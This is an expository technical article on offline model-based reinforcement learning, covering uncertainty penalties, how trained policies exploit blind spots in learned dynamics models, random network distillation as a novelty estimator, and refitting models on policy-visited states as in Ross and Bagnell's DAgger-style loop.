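# Refitting Novelty Estimators on Policy-Visited States and Training Penalties Against the Policy

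## How a policy gets around a learned uncertainty penalty

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns from rewards how to act. At every step the agent is in some state, takes an action, receives a reward (a single number) and moves to a new state. For example, the state may be a robot's sensor readings and the action a motor command, or the state may be a patient's vital signs and the action a treatment (*PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, Steier, 2025). The policy is the rule, usually a neural network, by which the agent picks an action in each state. Training changes the policy to increase the return, which is the total reward over time. Later rewards usually count for slightly less, because the sum multiplies a reward t steps ahead by γᵗ, where γ is slightly below 1.

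Many agents also learn two predictors, a dynamics model and a critic. The dynamics model takes a state and an action and predicts the next state and the reward, which lets the agent practise without acting in the real environment. The policy picks an action, the model predicts the result, and the policy picks again from the predicted state, for a set number of steps. Researchers call this an imagined rollout. The critic takes a state and an action and estimates the total future reward under the current policy, so training doesn't have to follow every run to the end.

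In online learning, the agent acts in the real environment while it trains. If the dynamics model wrongly predicts that a robot can lean far forward and stay upright, the robot leans, falls, and the fall is added to the data. Offline reinforcement learning lacks this correction because the algorithm trains on a fixed dataset, such as hospital records or the logs of an older robot controller, and cannot collect more data. Its success therefore depends heavily on coverage, meaning how well the dataset represents the states and actions that a given policy would visit. Theorists express coverage as a coefficient that grows as data on those states and actions become sparser. Steier notes that when the coefficient is infinite, no method can reliably improve the policy without further assumptions.

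### The penalised reward

A common remedy is to make poorly known places worth less. During imagined rollouts the algorithm replaces the reward r(s,a), for taking action a in state s, with

r̃(s,a) = r(s,a) − λu(s,a).

Here u(s,a) is an estimate of how uncertain the dynamics model is about state s and action a. The engineer chooses λ, the amount of reward subtracted per unit of uncertainty. Most often u comes from an ensemble, which is several versions of the model that start from different random weights or train on different samples of the data. Their predictions tend to differ more where data are thin than where data are plentiful, so their disagreement can serve as u. Another option is a novelty estimator, such as random network distillation, which scores how unlike the training data a state is. Penalties on uncertainty were still the typical method in 2026, according to *Regularized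 Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief* (2026), which also warns that inaccurate uncertainty estimates often make the resulting policies worse.

The formula comes from Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, and their derivation shows what it needs in order to work. Let G(s,a) stand for how far the model overrates the next step: the average true value of the next state it predicts, minus the average true value of the next state that really follows. Add up γG over everything the policy visits in the model, with later visits counting for less, and the result is exactly the gap between the predicted return and the true one. With the penalty included, this gives

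penalised return = true return + sum of (γG − λu) over the imagined visits.

If λu is at least as large as γG everywhere, the sum can never be positive. The penalised return is then a lower bound on the true return, so a policy with a high penalised return must do at least that well in reality. Yu and colleagues' proof of their guarantee assumes that u bounds the model's error at every state and action. They had no such u, so they used the largest standard deviation that any network in the ensemble predicted, said that this choice lacked theoretical guarantees, and left λ for the user to tune. They advise a larger λ if u underestimates the true error.

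Even so, the penalty helped. The method had a higher average score than its unpenalised predecessor on 11 of 12 datasets from D4RL, a standard offline benchmark of simulated walking and running bodies. On one of those 11, from a two-legged runner called the half-cheetah, the score rose from 9.7 to 63.3, where 100 is expert performance.

### Why optimisation finds the errors

Suppose a hundred candidate policies all have a true return of 1.0, and the model's estimates scatter around that figure. The policy with the highest estimate is the one whose return the model overestimates most. Training a policy amounts to a much larger search for a high estimate, made through many small changes that each raise it. Training favors a change whether it raises the true return or only the model's error, because either one raises the estimate.

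The penalty changes which model errors the policy can exploit. In the equation above, training pushes the policy to raise the true return plus the sum of γG − λu, so an overestimate that λu fully covers gives it no advantage. The policy can still gain from overestimation in blind spots, regions where the model is wrong but u is low. The penalty indirectly steers the search towards these regions by removing the gain from errors that u does detect.

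A more accurate model reduces the problem but does not remove it. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines a model as exploitable if it ranks some pair of policies in the opposite order from the real environment. For environments with finitely many states and actions, the paper proves that such a pair exists whenever the set of policies allows some continuous variation, unless the model ranks all policies correctly or either the model or the environment rates them all equally. Restricting the set to near-optimal policies does not prevent this. The theorem proves only that a reversed pair exists, and many reversals will be too small to matter.

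The same paper therefore bounds the size of these reversals. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the model's next-state probabilities are off by at most δ in total variation distance, no reversal can exceed roughly δ/(1−γ)². With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.001, an error small enough to make the model very good by most standards, the bound is 10, while the highest possible return is 100. Actual reversals may be much smaller, but the bound grows with the square of the planning horizon, and imagined training often relies on long horizons.

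### What happened when λ changed

Li, Krause and Hutter (2025), in *Offline Robotic World Model*, tested different values of λ on ANYmal D, a four-legged robot. They trained a dynamics model on data from an expert policy that walked at commanded speeds, used the variance among five ensemble members as u, and then trained new policies entirely inside the model. With λ at 0.5 or less, the policies earned high reward in the model but failed when the team tested them outside it: the robot collided with things or could not walk. With λ at 2.0 or more, the robot stood in place or made small, useless movements. With λ at 1.0, reward in the model rose steadily and the policy also worked in the outside test.

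Zymla, Thiele and Pitz (2026), in *Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty*, repeated the exercise in simulation. They had to write the offline code and find their own data because Li and colleagues had released neither. Without a penalty, their policy earned more reward in imagination and visited more uncertain states. Raising λ narrowed the gap between imagined and simulated return and also lowered the imagined reward.

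In both results, the penalty was too small. The unpenalised policy of Zymla and colleagues went to places where u was high, so a larger λ could deter those visits. Li and colleagues had also checked that ensemble disagreement rose with prediction error on trajectories whose true course they knew. That check covers only the trajectories tested, while a policy in training goes wherever the penalised score is highest, which may be somewhere else.

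### Three actions

A small example shows the difference between a penalty weight λ that is too low and an uncertainty estimate u that misses some of the model's errors. The policy makes a single decision among three actions, so reward and return are the same. Each action's score is its predicted return minus λu.

| Action | Predicted return | True return | u | Score, λ = 0.5 | Score, λ = 2 | Score, λ = 50 |
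|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (familiar) | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.05 | 0.975 | 0.9 | −1.5 |
| B (wrong, and u is high) | 3.0 | 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | −1.0 | −97.0 |
| C (wrong, and u is low) | 3.0 | 0 | 0.1 | 2.95 | 2.8 | −2.0 |

Without C, the policy prefers B to A at λ = 0.5 and gets a return of 0, much as the robot did under a weak penalty. At λ = 2 the penalty works as intended, because B's score drops to −1.0, A scores 0.9, and the policy picks A. With C included, still at λ = 2, the policy picks C and gets a return of 0. C's predicted return is as wrong as B's, but its u is only 0.1, so the penalty subtracts only 0.2 and leaves C with a score of 2.8.

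Could a larger λ fix this? A overtakes C once λ passes 40, and at λ = 50 it wins by −1.5 to −2.0. But every extra 0.01 of u now costs half a point of return. Consider a useful action D that is slightly unfamiliar, with a predicted and true return of 2.0 and the same u as C. It scores 1.8 at λ = 2 and −3.0 at λ = 50, so the policy passes over an action twice as good as A. Worse, an action that does nothing at all, with a return of 0 and a u of 0.01, scores −0.5 and beats A as well. (The λ values here have nothing to do with the robot's, since u has different units, but the robot that stood still had run into the same arithmetic.)

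Such caution can give up a lot of reward. Yu and colleagues took data from the half-cheetah learning to run and used it to train a policy with a reward for jumping instead. The best trajectory in the data scored 1808.6 under the new reward, while their policy averaged 4016.6 by reaching states that the data did not contain.

There is also a limit to what tuning λ can fix. A beats C at λ = 50 only because C's u is slightly higher than A's. If both had a u of 0.05, C would win at every λ. Whoever sets λ offline also can't see the true returns. C and D have the same u, and C has the higher prediction, so that person can't tell from the scores that C is the one to avoid.

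### Evidence that blind spots exist

Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Biased Dreams*, found something close to action C in the type of dynamics model behind Dreamer, a widely used family of agents that learn from images and train in imagination. On four simulated control tasks, they started 50-step imagined rollouts from both familiar and unfamiliar states and replayed the same actions in the simulator. From unfamiliar starts, ensemble disagreement began high and quickly fell to the level seen from familiar starts, but the error in the predicted body positions kept growing. Predicted rewards were also systematically too high. They attribute this to the model drawing rollouts back towards states that resemble the training data, whether or not the real body would end up there. They present the plots behind this explanation as observations, not proof.

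Disagreement can even fall as the model's error rises. Khan and Šiljak (2026), in *Nothing to Disagree About*, tested a model that predicts image features in a simulated task where a disc pushes a T-shaped block. Making the floor slippery multiplied the error in the block's predicted position by 2.79 and the disagreement by 0.77. On the ordinary floor, disagreement was a fair guide to error one step ahead, with a rank correlation of 0.56 (1 means it orders cases exactly as error does, 0 means no relation), but the correlation was only 0.22 by the fifteenth imagined step. They used three ensemble members and one task, so the numbers may not carry over to other models.

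Vakalis (2026), in *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models*, measured error in the features themselves for a similar model with five predictors. The rank correlation was 0.678 on states that a task policy reaches, but 0.027 under random actions, which is indistinguishable from zero. This is awkward for a penalty, which is meant to work on states far from the data.

These experiments show that u and the true error can diverge, but not how often a policy encounters such cases during training, because none of them trained a policy against u. All three also used image-based models. In models of joint angles and velocities, like the one for the walking robot, disagreement has generally tracked the error better, as Berger and colleagues acknowledge.

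Two countermeasures target the blind spot directly without changing λ. Refitting adds the states that the current policy reaches to the training data and retrains the estimator, so that visiting C changes C's score. Adversarial co-training trains a second learner, such as the dynamics model or the critic, to lower the policy's estimated value while the policy trains to raise it. This lowers predictions like C's 3.0 where the data do not support them.

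## What a revisited state can be labelled with, and what each label does to the penalty

An estimator is trained on pairs of inputs and target outputs, so each state that the current policy reaches needs a label before it can be used for refitting. There are four kinds of label, and the choice among them determines whether the penalty on that state rises or falls.

| Label | What it records | Who supplies it | What it costs | Available offline? |
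|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | The true next state and reward | The real environment | A real run, with its time, wear and danger | Only for actions already in the dataset |
| Membership | Whether the state came from the trusted dataset or from the policy | The training program's own records | Almost nothing | Always |
| Judgement | A verdict on a state or output | A person, a checking program or a stronger model | A person's time, or computing | Yes, if the judge can assess a state without a real run |
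| Self-generated | A number or prediction from the system's own networks | The system itself | Computing | Always |

Of the four labels, only an outcome label measures the dynamics model's error directly, because it compares the true result with the predicted one.

Membership labels are easy to assign because they don't require judging whether a state is good. Rezaeifar, Dadashi and colleagues (2021) point out in *Offline Reinforcement Learning as Anti-Exploration* that the dataset supplies plenty of positive examples, but negative ones are hard to define. With real negatives, they add, one could simply train a binary classifier. To test their novelty estimators, they had to make up negatives by drawing actions at random, adding noise to recorded actions, and shuffling recorded actions among states. Any of these could by chance be a good action. Some methods still train a classifier on presumed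 negatives.

A user can give judgement labels to states that nobody has visited. In *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019) first trained a dynamics model on random movements. Their algorithm then used that model to search for informative imagined trajectories, including ones with a high reward under the current reward model, and a user marked each step as good, neutral or unsafe. They trained the reward model on these labels and repeated the search. In a two-dimensional navigation task with a simulated user, the final reward model detected every unsafe state and the agent never entered one. Agents from the comparison methods had a failure rate of 75%.

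The user in this scheme judges the step the model displays, not whether the real environment would produce it. If the model shows action C from the earlier example leading to its predicted return of 3.0, a sensible user will approve it.

### Why an imagined state has no outcome to record

Suppose an imagined rollout starts from a recorded state s and the policy picks an action a that nobody took in s. An outcome label for this pair would be the next state and reward that the real environment produces after a, which the dataset doesn't contain. Getting a label is harder one step later, because the state itself is now a prediction and the real body may be unable to reach it.

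The remaining candidate label is the model's own prediction. Training a single model on this label doesn't change it, because the model already outputs that prediction. Training a whole ensemble on one member's prediction makes the members agree, so u falls while the error stays the same.

A cleverer algorithm cannot get around this. Everything an offline program computes depends only on the dataset, some random numbers and its designers' choices. If two environments would produce exactly the same dataset but differ in what C does, the program predicts the same outcome for C in both, so it is wrong in at least one. Any change that an offline refit makes to C's score therefore reflects an assumption, for example that unfamiliar actions are bad or that similar actions have similar effects. Some assumptions are good, and offline learning can't do without them, but they add no facts about the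 world. A judge can add prior knowledge from outside the dataset, but not an observation of C. Transitions from real runs do add facts about the world, and theorists have proved guarantees for refitting on them.

### Random network distillation

The novelty estimator at the centre of this debate gets its labels from a network that knows nothing about the task. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, use two networks. The target network f has random weights that never change, and it turns each state x into a list of numbers with no particular meaning. The predictor network g trains to reproduce those numbers on the states in the data. The novelty of a state is the squared distance between the two outputs,

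u(x) = ‖g(x) − f(x)‖².

The predictor's error is small on states like those in its training data and usually larger elsewhere. Since f has an output for every state, the predictor can train on any state, real or imagined.

Predicting the meaningless output of f avoids a problem with predicting something meaningful, such as the next state. An agent that earns a bonus for failing to predict the next state can collect it forever by watching television static, which is unpredictable. The output of f depends only on its input, so there is nothing random to predict. This design also means that u measures only familiarity. A low value is evidence that the predictor has trained on something similar, but the dynamics model may still be wrong about what follows.

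Burda and colleagues tested the idea on images of handwritten digits. They trained predictors on a mixture of zeros and one other digit, keeping the total number of images fixed and varying how many were of the other digit. The error on new images of that digit fell as the training data included more examples of it.

The estimator was built for exploration, where the agent receives r + λu and so seeks out unfamiliar states. It was tested on Montezuma's Revenge, a video game in which rewards are hundreds of steps apart. The best agent often found 22 of the 24 rooms on the first level.

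Rezaeifar and colleagues turned the sign around and subtracted the bonus, which they call anti-exploration. They show that it matters where the subtraction happens. Their method has no dynamics model, so what the policy exploits is errors in the critic. The critic trains on recorded pairs of state and action, and novelty is close to zero on all of those, so a penalty on the recorded reward would do almost nothing. The overestimates come in through the next action, which the policy chooses and which may be in no record. They therefore subtract the penalty there, and the critic trains towards

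r + γ[Q(s′,a′) − λu(s′,a′)],

where Q is the critic's current estimate, s′ is the recorded next state and a′ is the policy's action in it.

### Which way a refit moves the penalty

In exploration, the predictor keeps training on the states the agent visits, so the novelty bonus for those states shrinks and the agent moves on. Burda and colleagues saw this in agents that received only the bonus and no game reward. The agents interacted with objects in the game for a while, but had no incentive to continue once the interaction became repetitive. The bonus should shrink in this way because the agent has already seen what happens in those states and trained on the result, so there is less left to find out.

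The same update is harmful when u is a penalty and the visit came with no outcome. In the digit experiment, the predictor's error on a kind of image was lower when the training set had more examples of that kind, even for images it had never seen. Training the predictor on an imagined state would therefore lower the penalty there, and probably on neighbouring states, without making the dynamics model any more accurate about them.

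A result from Zanger, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Equivalence of Random Network Distillation, Deep Ensembles, and Bayesian Inference*, makes this exact in an idealised case. For infinitely wide networks they prove that the expected squared error of random network distillation equals, up to a constant factor, the variance among the predictions of an ensemble. If X is the list of training inputs, the variance at a state x is

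κ(x,x) − 2wκ(X,x) + wκ(X,X)wᵀ.

Here κ gives the covariance between an untrained network's outputs at two inputs, and w holds the weights a trained network gives its training labels when it predicts at x. If x is one of the training inputs, w puts a weight of 1 on that input and 0 on all the others, so the three terms become κ(x,x) − 2κ(x,x) + κ(x,x), which is zero.

This formula does not include the training answers, so adding C to the inputs reduces the variance at C to zero whether its answer was the true outcome, the model's own guess or a random number. In this limit, the members of an ensemble of dynamics models trained on its own imagined transitions would no longer disagree about them. Real networks have finite width, and Zanger and colleagues leave open how they behave. In a small test with ten training points, the gap between distillation error and ensemble variance shrank as the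 networks got wider.

*From Novelty to Imitation* (Chaudhary and Behera, 2025) describes an offline method that avoids this problem. It starts with a few expert demonstrations and a large dataset that has no rewards. The method trains the predictor only on the expert transitions, then gives every transition in the large dataset a reward equal to minus its distillation error. These self-generated labels favor transitions that resemble the expert's. According to the paper, the rewards avoid contamination because the predictor never trains on non-expert transitions.

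They also offer a theorem that the error is higher on average over the large dataset than over the expert data. They assume that some region outside the expert data has a higher error than the expert data. The proof then takes the average error over everything outside the expert data to be at least as high as the error in that region, which does not follow. If the error were close to zero everywhere else outside the expert data, the average over the large dataset could be lower than the expert average. A blind spot is a region outside the expert data where the error is close to zero, so the theorem cannot rule blind spots out.

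### Actions C and D again

In the earlier example, at λ = 2, action C scored higher than the familiar action A (2.8 to 0.9) because C's predicted return of 3.0 was wrong and its u was only 0.1. Suppose training now adds C to the data.

If the agent runs C in the real environment, the outcome label brings C's predicted return down to 0. C's score can then be no higher than 0, so A scores higher. If C is added to the predictor's data with no outcome, its predicted return stays at 3.0 and u drops to 0. C's score rises from 2.8 to 3.0, so the refit makes the mistake of choosing C more attractive. If the algorithm instead marks C as outside the dataset and trains u up to 2.0, C's score falls to 3.0 − 2 × 2.0 = −1.0, and A again scores higher.

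Marking C as outside gives the right result here and needs no interaction with the environment. Once C is marked, action D has the highest score, 1.8, so the policy visits it next. D also had a u of 0.1, but its predicted return of 2.0 was correct. D is not in the dataset either, and a rule that marks whatever the policy visits as outside will treat it just like C.

| What the refit does with C and D | Score of C | Score of D | Score of A | Policy picks | True return |
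|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.8 | 1.8 | 0.9 | C | 0 |
| Records true outcomes (u falls to 0) | 0 | 2.0 | 0.9 | D | 2.0 |
| Adds both to the predictor's data only (u falls to 0) | 3.0 | 2.0 | 0.9 | C | 0 |
| Marks both as outside the dataset (u rises to 2.0) | −1.0 | −2.0 | 0.9 | A | 1.0 |

Marking both actions as outside makes the policy miss a real gain of 1.0, the difference between D and A. This is still better than doing nothing, which ends in a return of 0. Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how many of the unfamiliar actions that look good are like C and how many are like D, and the membership labels contain no information about that.

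Lowering u is right in the second row, where D's score rises from 1.8 to 2.0 because the agent has tried D and found the prediction correct. In the third row, u changes in the same way even though nothing has been learned. A judge could also tell C from D, but only by knowing what the two actions really do.

### Can the estimator separate unfamiliar actions at all?

All of this assumes that distillation error is low on the dataset and high away from it, which researchers have disagreed about. Rezaeifar and colleagues compared the errors on recorded actions with those on their made-up negatives, using data from a simulated two-legged walker. They found little difference and concluded that random network distillation is "not discriminative enough" for this job. They switched to an autoencoder, a network that compresses an action and tries to reconstruct it, and used the reconstruction error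 as u. The resulting agent averaged 50.3 on twelve simulated walking and running datasets, compared with 52.3 for conservative Q-learning, the best earlier method in their comparison.

Nikulin, Kurenkov and colleagues (2023), in *Anti-Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, repeated the comparison on the same walker data and got a very different result. Their distillation error separated recorded actions from random and noisy ones about as well as the disagreement among 25 trained critics. They found one discrepancy in the earlier team's published code, where the predictor had two fewer layers than its target. A predictor that is too small can't match the target even on the training data, so familiar actions also get high errors. Nikulin and colleagues don't claim this was the cause, because the 2021 paper doesn't list the settings behind its final results.

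Despite its good separation, the estimator scored below conservative Q-learning when they plugged it into soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm that trains a policy and a critic together. They suspected that the policy was failing to bring the penalty down, so they tested this by removing the critic. This left the policy with nothing to do except minimise the penalty, apart from a small term that kept its actions varied. Recorded actions have the lowest penalty by design, so a policy that succeeds should end up close to them. They ran the test on three datasets, with three random seeds each.

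The policy failed with all but one design of the target network. Its penalty stayed far above that of the recorded actions, and its distance from those actions sometimes grew during training. The common design, which joins state and action into one long input, was among those that failed. The design that worked uses feature-wise linear modulation, in which the state sets a scale and a shift for each feature that the network computes from the action. With this target, the policy reduced its penalty and learned to imitate the recorded behaviour.

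A toy problem with two-dimensional actions suggests why. With the joined input, the directions of decreasing penalty were noisy and pointed to the minimum only from nearby, whereas with modulation they were smooth and pointed to it from everywhere. A policy trains by following these directions, so a penalty can be accurate at every point and still fail to guide the policy back to the data.

The repaired method averaged 85.2 on 18 walking and running datasets, level with strong ensemble methods and well above the 73.6 of conservative Q-learning. Both distillation networks stay frozen while the policy trains, so the policy's own actions never enter the predictor's data. Real outcomes still affect the policy through the penalty weight, which Nikulin and colleagues chose separately for each dataset, with values from 0.1 to 25, by running the resulting policies in the simulator. They estimate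 that satisfactory results take at least five such trials, which someone working with hospital records could not run because they would have no simulator.

Their findings address the 2021 claim only for random and noisy actions, which are easy negatives. A histogram of such actions can miss the ones that attract a policy in training, which have a high critic estimate and a low penalty. The critic-free experiment doesn't test these actions either, because without a critic nothing draws the policy towards an action like C.

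### Better targets

The work since then has mostly changed what the predictor has to imitate. Yang, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *Exploration and Anti-Exploration with Distributional Random Network Distillation*, object that the original score is uneven before training and, after training, poorly matches how often states appear in the data. Their variant has many fixed random targets. Each time a state appears in training, the algorithm draws one target at random and trains the predictor towards its output. After n appearances, the predictor's best possible output is the average of the n draws. The variance of this average around the mean of all the targets is proportional to 1/n, so the size of the scatter gives an estimate of n. The final score combines this estimate, in the form 1/√n, with the ordinary distillation error.

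On 100 randomly generated datasets, the new scores were closer to 1/√n than the original ones, with an average divergence of 0.048 compared with 0.095. So if refitting includes 100 imagined visits to C in the predictor's data, the counting part of C's penalty falls to a tenth of what it was after one visit, even though those visits provide no new information about what C does.

The variant averaged 86.0 on the walking and running datasets, against 82.6 for the method of Nikulin and colleagues. On six maze datasets, the scores were 76.0 and 60.9. The maze gap deserves some caution because Yang and colleagues took the lower scores from another team's evaluation over ten seeds, whereas Nikulin and colleagues had themselves reported 76.6 on the mazes over four seeds. The scores also varied widely between seeds, with standard deviations above 25 points on several mazes.

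*Mitigating Overgeneralization in RND via Spectral Target Design* (Jeong, Lee and colleagues, 2026) shows a case where a predictor learns to copy its target even on unfamiliar states, so its error can no longer separate them from familiar ones. Burda and colleagues had considered this possibility, but their digit experiment persuaded them that ordinary training doesn't cause it. Jeong, Lee and colleagues trained a standard predictor on points along a circle, and its errors in the empty middle, well away from any data, overlapped with those on the circle itself. If a dynamics model were wrong in the middle, the predictor's error would not reliably reveal it.

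Their explanation, again for very wide networks, splits the target function into independent patterns. The error that remains in pattern i is proportional to

(ρ/(ℓᵢ + ρ))² qᵢ,

where ℓᵢ is how readily the predictor learns the pattern, qᵢ is how strongly the target varies along it, and ρ is a small constant. Patterns that the predictor learns easily leave almost no error, because the first factor is close to zero. Hard patterns can leave a large error, but only if the target contains them. In the standard design the two networks have the same architecture, so the target consists mostly of patterns that the predictor finds easy, and little error survives even far from the data.

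The remedy is a target made of random waves of the form √2 cos(ω·x + b), whose typical wavelength the engineer chooses. Short waves are hard to extrapolate beyond the data, so the error rises there. With this target, the same kind of agent averaged 87.8 on the walking and running datasets, about two points above the distributional variant. On the mazes it averaged 76.6, less than a point above that variant and about the same as ReBRAC, which scored 76.9 by keeping the policy near the recorded actions without a novelty estimator. Jeong and colleagues also tuned the wavelength and the penalty weight for each dataset. They warn that very short waves make sensor noise look like novelty.

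A better target could remove the blind spot without a refit by raising C's u from 0.1 towards 2.0. It would do the same to D if D is equally far from the data, because u measures only that distance.

A target can also carry information about the task. *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) applies the penalty to a language model that generates N answers to a question, of which the one with the highest score from a learned reward model is kept. The predictor is trained once, on typical answers, to reproduce the reward model's internal features, and its error lowers the score of unusual answers. On school mathematics problems with N = 512, the chosen answer was correct 71.2% of the time without a penalty. At the same penalty weight, accuracy rose to 74.9% with a random network as the target and to 81.0% with the reward model's features. These features reflect what the reward model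 responds to, so an error in predicting them is more likely to be relevant to the score than an error in predicting random outputs. The test is milder than policy training, though, because the language model only generates 512 candidates and is not trained to find answers that the predictor misses.

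## Refitting the model on transitions observed under the current policy

When the agent may act in the real system, it observes the outcome at every state its policy reaches. Refitting on these outcomes can correct the dynamics model itself as well as change how familiar a state looks. Control engineers have long fitted a model to early data, used it to design a controller, collected more data where the controller failed, and then refitted the model. Ross and Bagnell (2012), in *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, turned this practice into an algorithm and proved a guarantee for it. "Agnostic" means that the true system need not be among the models the algorithm can choose from.

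The setup uses costs instead of rewards, so lower totals are better. The engineer knows the cost of every state and action, and the algorithm has to learn only the dynamics.

### Two mismatch factors

Consider first a batch method, which collects all its data before it plans anything. It draws state-action pairs from a fixed exploration distribution, such as the states and actions of a human expert, and observes what follows each one. It then fits a model and plans a policy π̂ inside that model. For any other policy π′, Ross and Bagnell prove that

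J(π̂) ≤ J(π′) + ε_plan + ½[c(π̂) + c(π′)]·H·ε.

J is a policy's true expected total cost. ε_plan is how much lower the expected total cost of π′ is than that of π̂ in the learned model, so it is at most zero if the planning is perfect. ε is the model's average error on the exploration distribution. For a single state and action, this error is the sum, over all next states, of the absolute difference between the predicted and true probabilities, so it lies between 0 and 2. H converts one-step errors into errors in total cost and equals γC/(1−γ)², where C is the difference between the highest and lowest cost of a step.

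The mismatch factor c(π) is a coverage coefficient. It is the largest ratio, over all state-action pairs, of how often π visits a pair to how often the exploration distribution does.

The comparison policy's factor, c(π′), is unavoidable because no method can guarantee matching a policy that mostly visits states with very little data. The engineer can keep it small for good policies by exploring the states they visit. The learned policy's factor, c(π̂), is harder to control because π̂ does not exist until the data have been collected.

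Suppose the model is completely wrong about one state-action pair, with an error of 2, and right about all others. If the pair makes up one in 10,000 exploration samples, ε is 0.0002. A policy that spends half its time on that pair has an average error of 1 along its own path. This is 5,000 times ε, and the policy's mismatch factor is also 5,000. If the exploration distribution never includes the pair, ε is zero and the factor is infinite.

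Ross and Bagnell expect bad cases like this in practice, since planning favors states and actions whose cost the model underestimates. If the exploration data come from running an existing policy, the new policy can be arbitrarily worse than the old one. Sampling all states and actions evenly would cap the factor, but only at the number of state-action pairs, and the engineer would need to be able to put the system into any state.

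### The loop

Their remedy is to collect data in rounds:

1. Plan a policy πₙ in the current model.
2. Collect new transitions from the real system, each with a coin toss. On heads, draw a state and action from the exploration distribution and record what follows. On tails, run πₙ from a starting state, stop at a random step and record the last transition.
3. Add the new transitions to all those from earlier rounds.
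4. Refit the model on the whole pool and return to step 1.

The method is called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, after an earlier algorithm for imitating experts. After N rounds there are N policies. Let π_best be the one with the lowest true cost, and let π_mix be a mixture that picks one of the N at random at the start of each run and follows it to the end. Theorem 4.1 of the paper states that, for any comparison policy π′,

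J(π_best) ≤ J(π_mix) ≤ J(π′) + ε_plan + c(π′)·H·(ε_model + ε_regret),

where ε_plan is now an average over the rounds. The learned policy's mismatch factor has gone, and a short calculation shows why.

A policy's cost in the model differs from its true cost by at most H/2 times the model's average error along that policy's own path, so comparing two policies involves the error along both paths. The batch method measures error only on the exploration distribution, so it must multiply that error by c(π̂) to bound the error along one path and by c(π′) to bound it along the other. In the loop, half of each round's data come from πₙ itself, which gives the error along its path directly. Only the error along the path of π′ must still be bounded using the exploration distribution. Since c(π′) is at least 1, the errors along the two paths add up to at most c(π′) times the sum of the error along πₙ's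 path and the error on the exploration distribution. That sum is twice the average error on the round's mixed data, and multiplying by H/2 gives the factor c(π′)·H in the theorem.

In the example above, the model's mistake produced an average error of only 0.0002 on the batch data. Once πₙ spends half its time on the bad pair, the average error on the mixed data is about 0.5, so the mistake will strongly affect the next refit.

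### What "no-regret" means

In each round, the algorithm fits a model, plans a policy in it, and then collects data that depend on that policy. The model has therefore not been fitted to that round's data, and its errors influence which data are collected.

Online learning theory deals with this by comparing the sequence of models with a single fixed one. Regret is the average loss of the models, each measured on the data from its own round, minus the average loss of the best fixed model chosen in hindsight. A learning algorithm is no-regret if this difference shrinks to zero as the number of rounds N grows, whatever data arrive. It typically shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, so a hundred times as many rounds reduce it tenfold. In the theorem, ε_regret is this difference and ε_model is the error of the best fixed model.

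Refitting on the whole pool, with a small term that discourages extreme parameters, is a no-regret algorithm when the loss is convex (bowl-shaped, with no separate valleys). The loss is convex for least-squares fitting of a linear model but generally not for neural networks, so this part of the guarantee does not automatically extend to them.

ε_regret approaches zero as the number of rounds grows. If the planning also works and the exploration distribution covers a good policy, then either the loop has found a good policy or no model in the class predicts the pooled data well. In the second case, the engineer knows that a richer model class is needed. The batch method can fit its data almost perfectly and still produce a terrible policy, so the engineer can't conclude from a bad policy that the model class is too limited.

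The guarantee covers the best policy and the mixture, but not the last policy, which is the one most people would deploy. The states visited might keep changing from one policy to the next, and the last model has not been fitted to data from the policy planned in it. Ross and Bagnell prove that the last policy does about as well as the mixture if the distributions of visited states settle into a small region, but they cannot guarantee that this happens. Finding the best policy takes further real runs to compare performance, while using the mixture does not. Averaging over rounds is also a standard remedy for training that cycles.

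### The helicopter experiments

Ross and Bagnell tested the loop on a simulated helicopter with 21 state variables and four controls. The tasks were to hover in strong random disturbances and to fly the nose-in funnel, in which the helicopter circles an axis four times with its nose pointing at it. All the models were linear, so none could match the helicopter's nonlinear dynamics exactly. In one version of the hover task, the controls also acted with a one-step delay, which no model based on the current state alone can represent.

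In the hovering task, each method collected 100 transitions per round, for 50 rounds without the delay and 100 rounds with it. In the funnel task, each method collected 500 transitions per round for 100 rounds. Every experiment ran 20 times with different random seeds. The three exploration distributions were noisy points around the desired trajectory, the flights of an expert controller, and the same controller's flights with noise added to its commands.

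The loop beat the batch method on both tasks with all three distributions. In each version of the hover task, the batch method reached good performance with only one of the three, while the loop eventually did well with any of them. The loop also learned to hover better than the expert. The expert controller came from a linear approximation that is accurate close to the hover position, but the disturbances kept pushing the helicopter away from that position. The loop fitted its linear model to the states the helicopter reached.

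The other baseline was an earlier algorithm by Abbeel and Ng, which uses expert data in the first round and data from its own policies after that. On the hover task it improved at first and then plateaued, and on the funnel it improved only slightly. Ross and Bagnell attribute this to the lack of exploration data after the first round. By the fiftieth round of hovering, the expert's transitions made up only 2% of the pool, so a linear model that could not fit all the data could fit them poorly with little increase in its total error. The model then becomes accurate in the states the current policy visits but not in those a better policy would visit, so planning cannot find the better policy. Keeping exploration at half of the data prevents this.

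### The same loop on real robots

Robotics groups have recently applied the idea to much larger dynamics models, which predict camera images from a robot's actions. These models readily show the mismatch that motivates the loop. In *Do Robotic World Models Really Follow Actions?*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained six of them on expert demonstrations and replayed 1,750 action sequences in a simulator to get the true outcomes. The error in the predicted path of the robot's hand was 2.2 to 4.8 centimetres higher for sequences that departed from the expert's, including some from learned policies. This score gives visibly broken videos a fixed error. Training on a wider range of actions nearly halved one model's overall error and cut another's by about a quarter.

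Guo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *VLAW*, ran a loop similar to Ross and Bagnell's 2012 one on a real robot arm that stacked blocks, opened books, wiped a whiteboard, scooped snacks and drew circles. In each of two rounds, they recorded 50 runs of the current policy per type of task, added them to the pool and refitted the model. They also included the model's original large training dataset, much as Ross and Bagnell keep exploration data in every round. The policy then practised in the refitted model.

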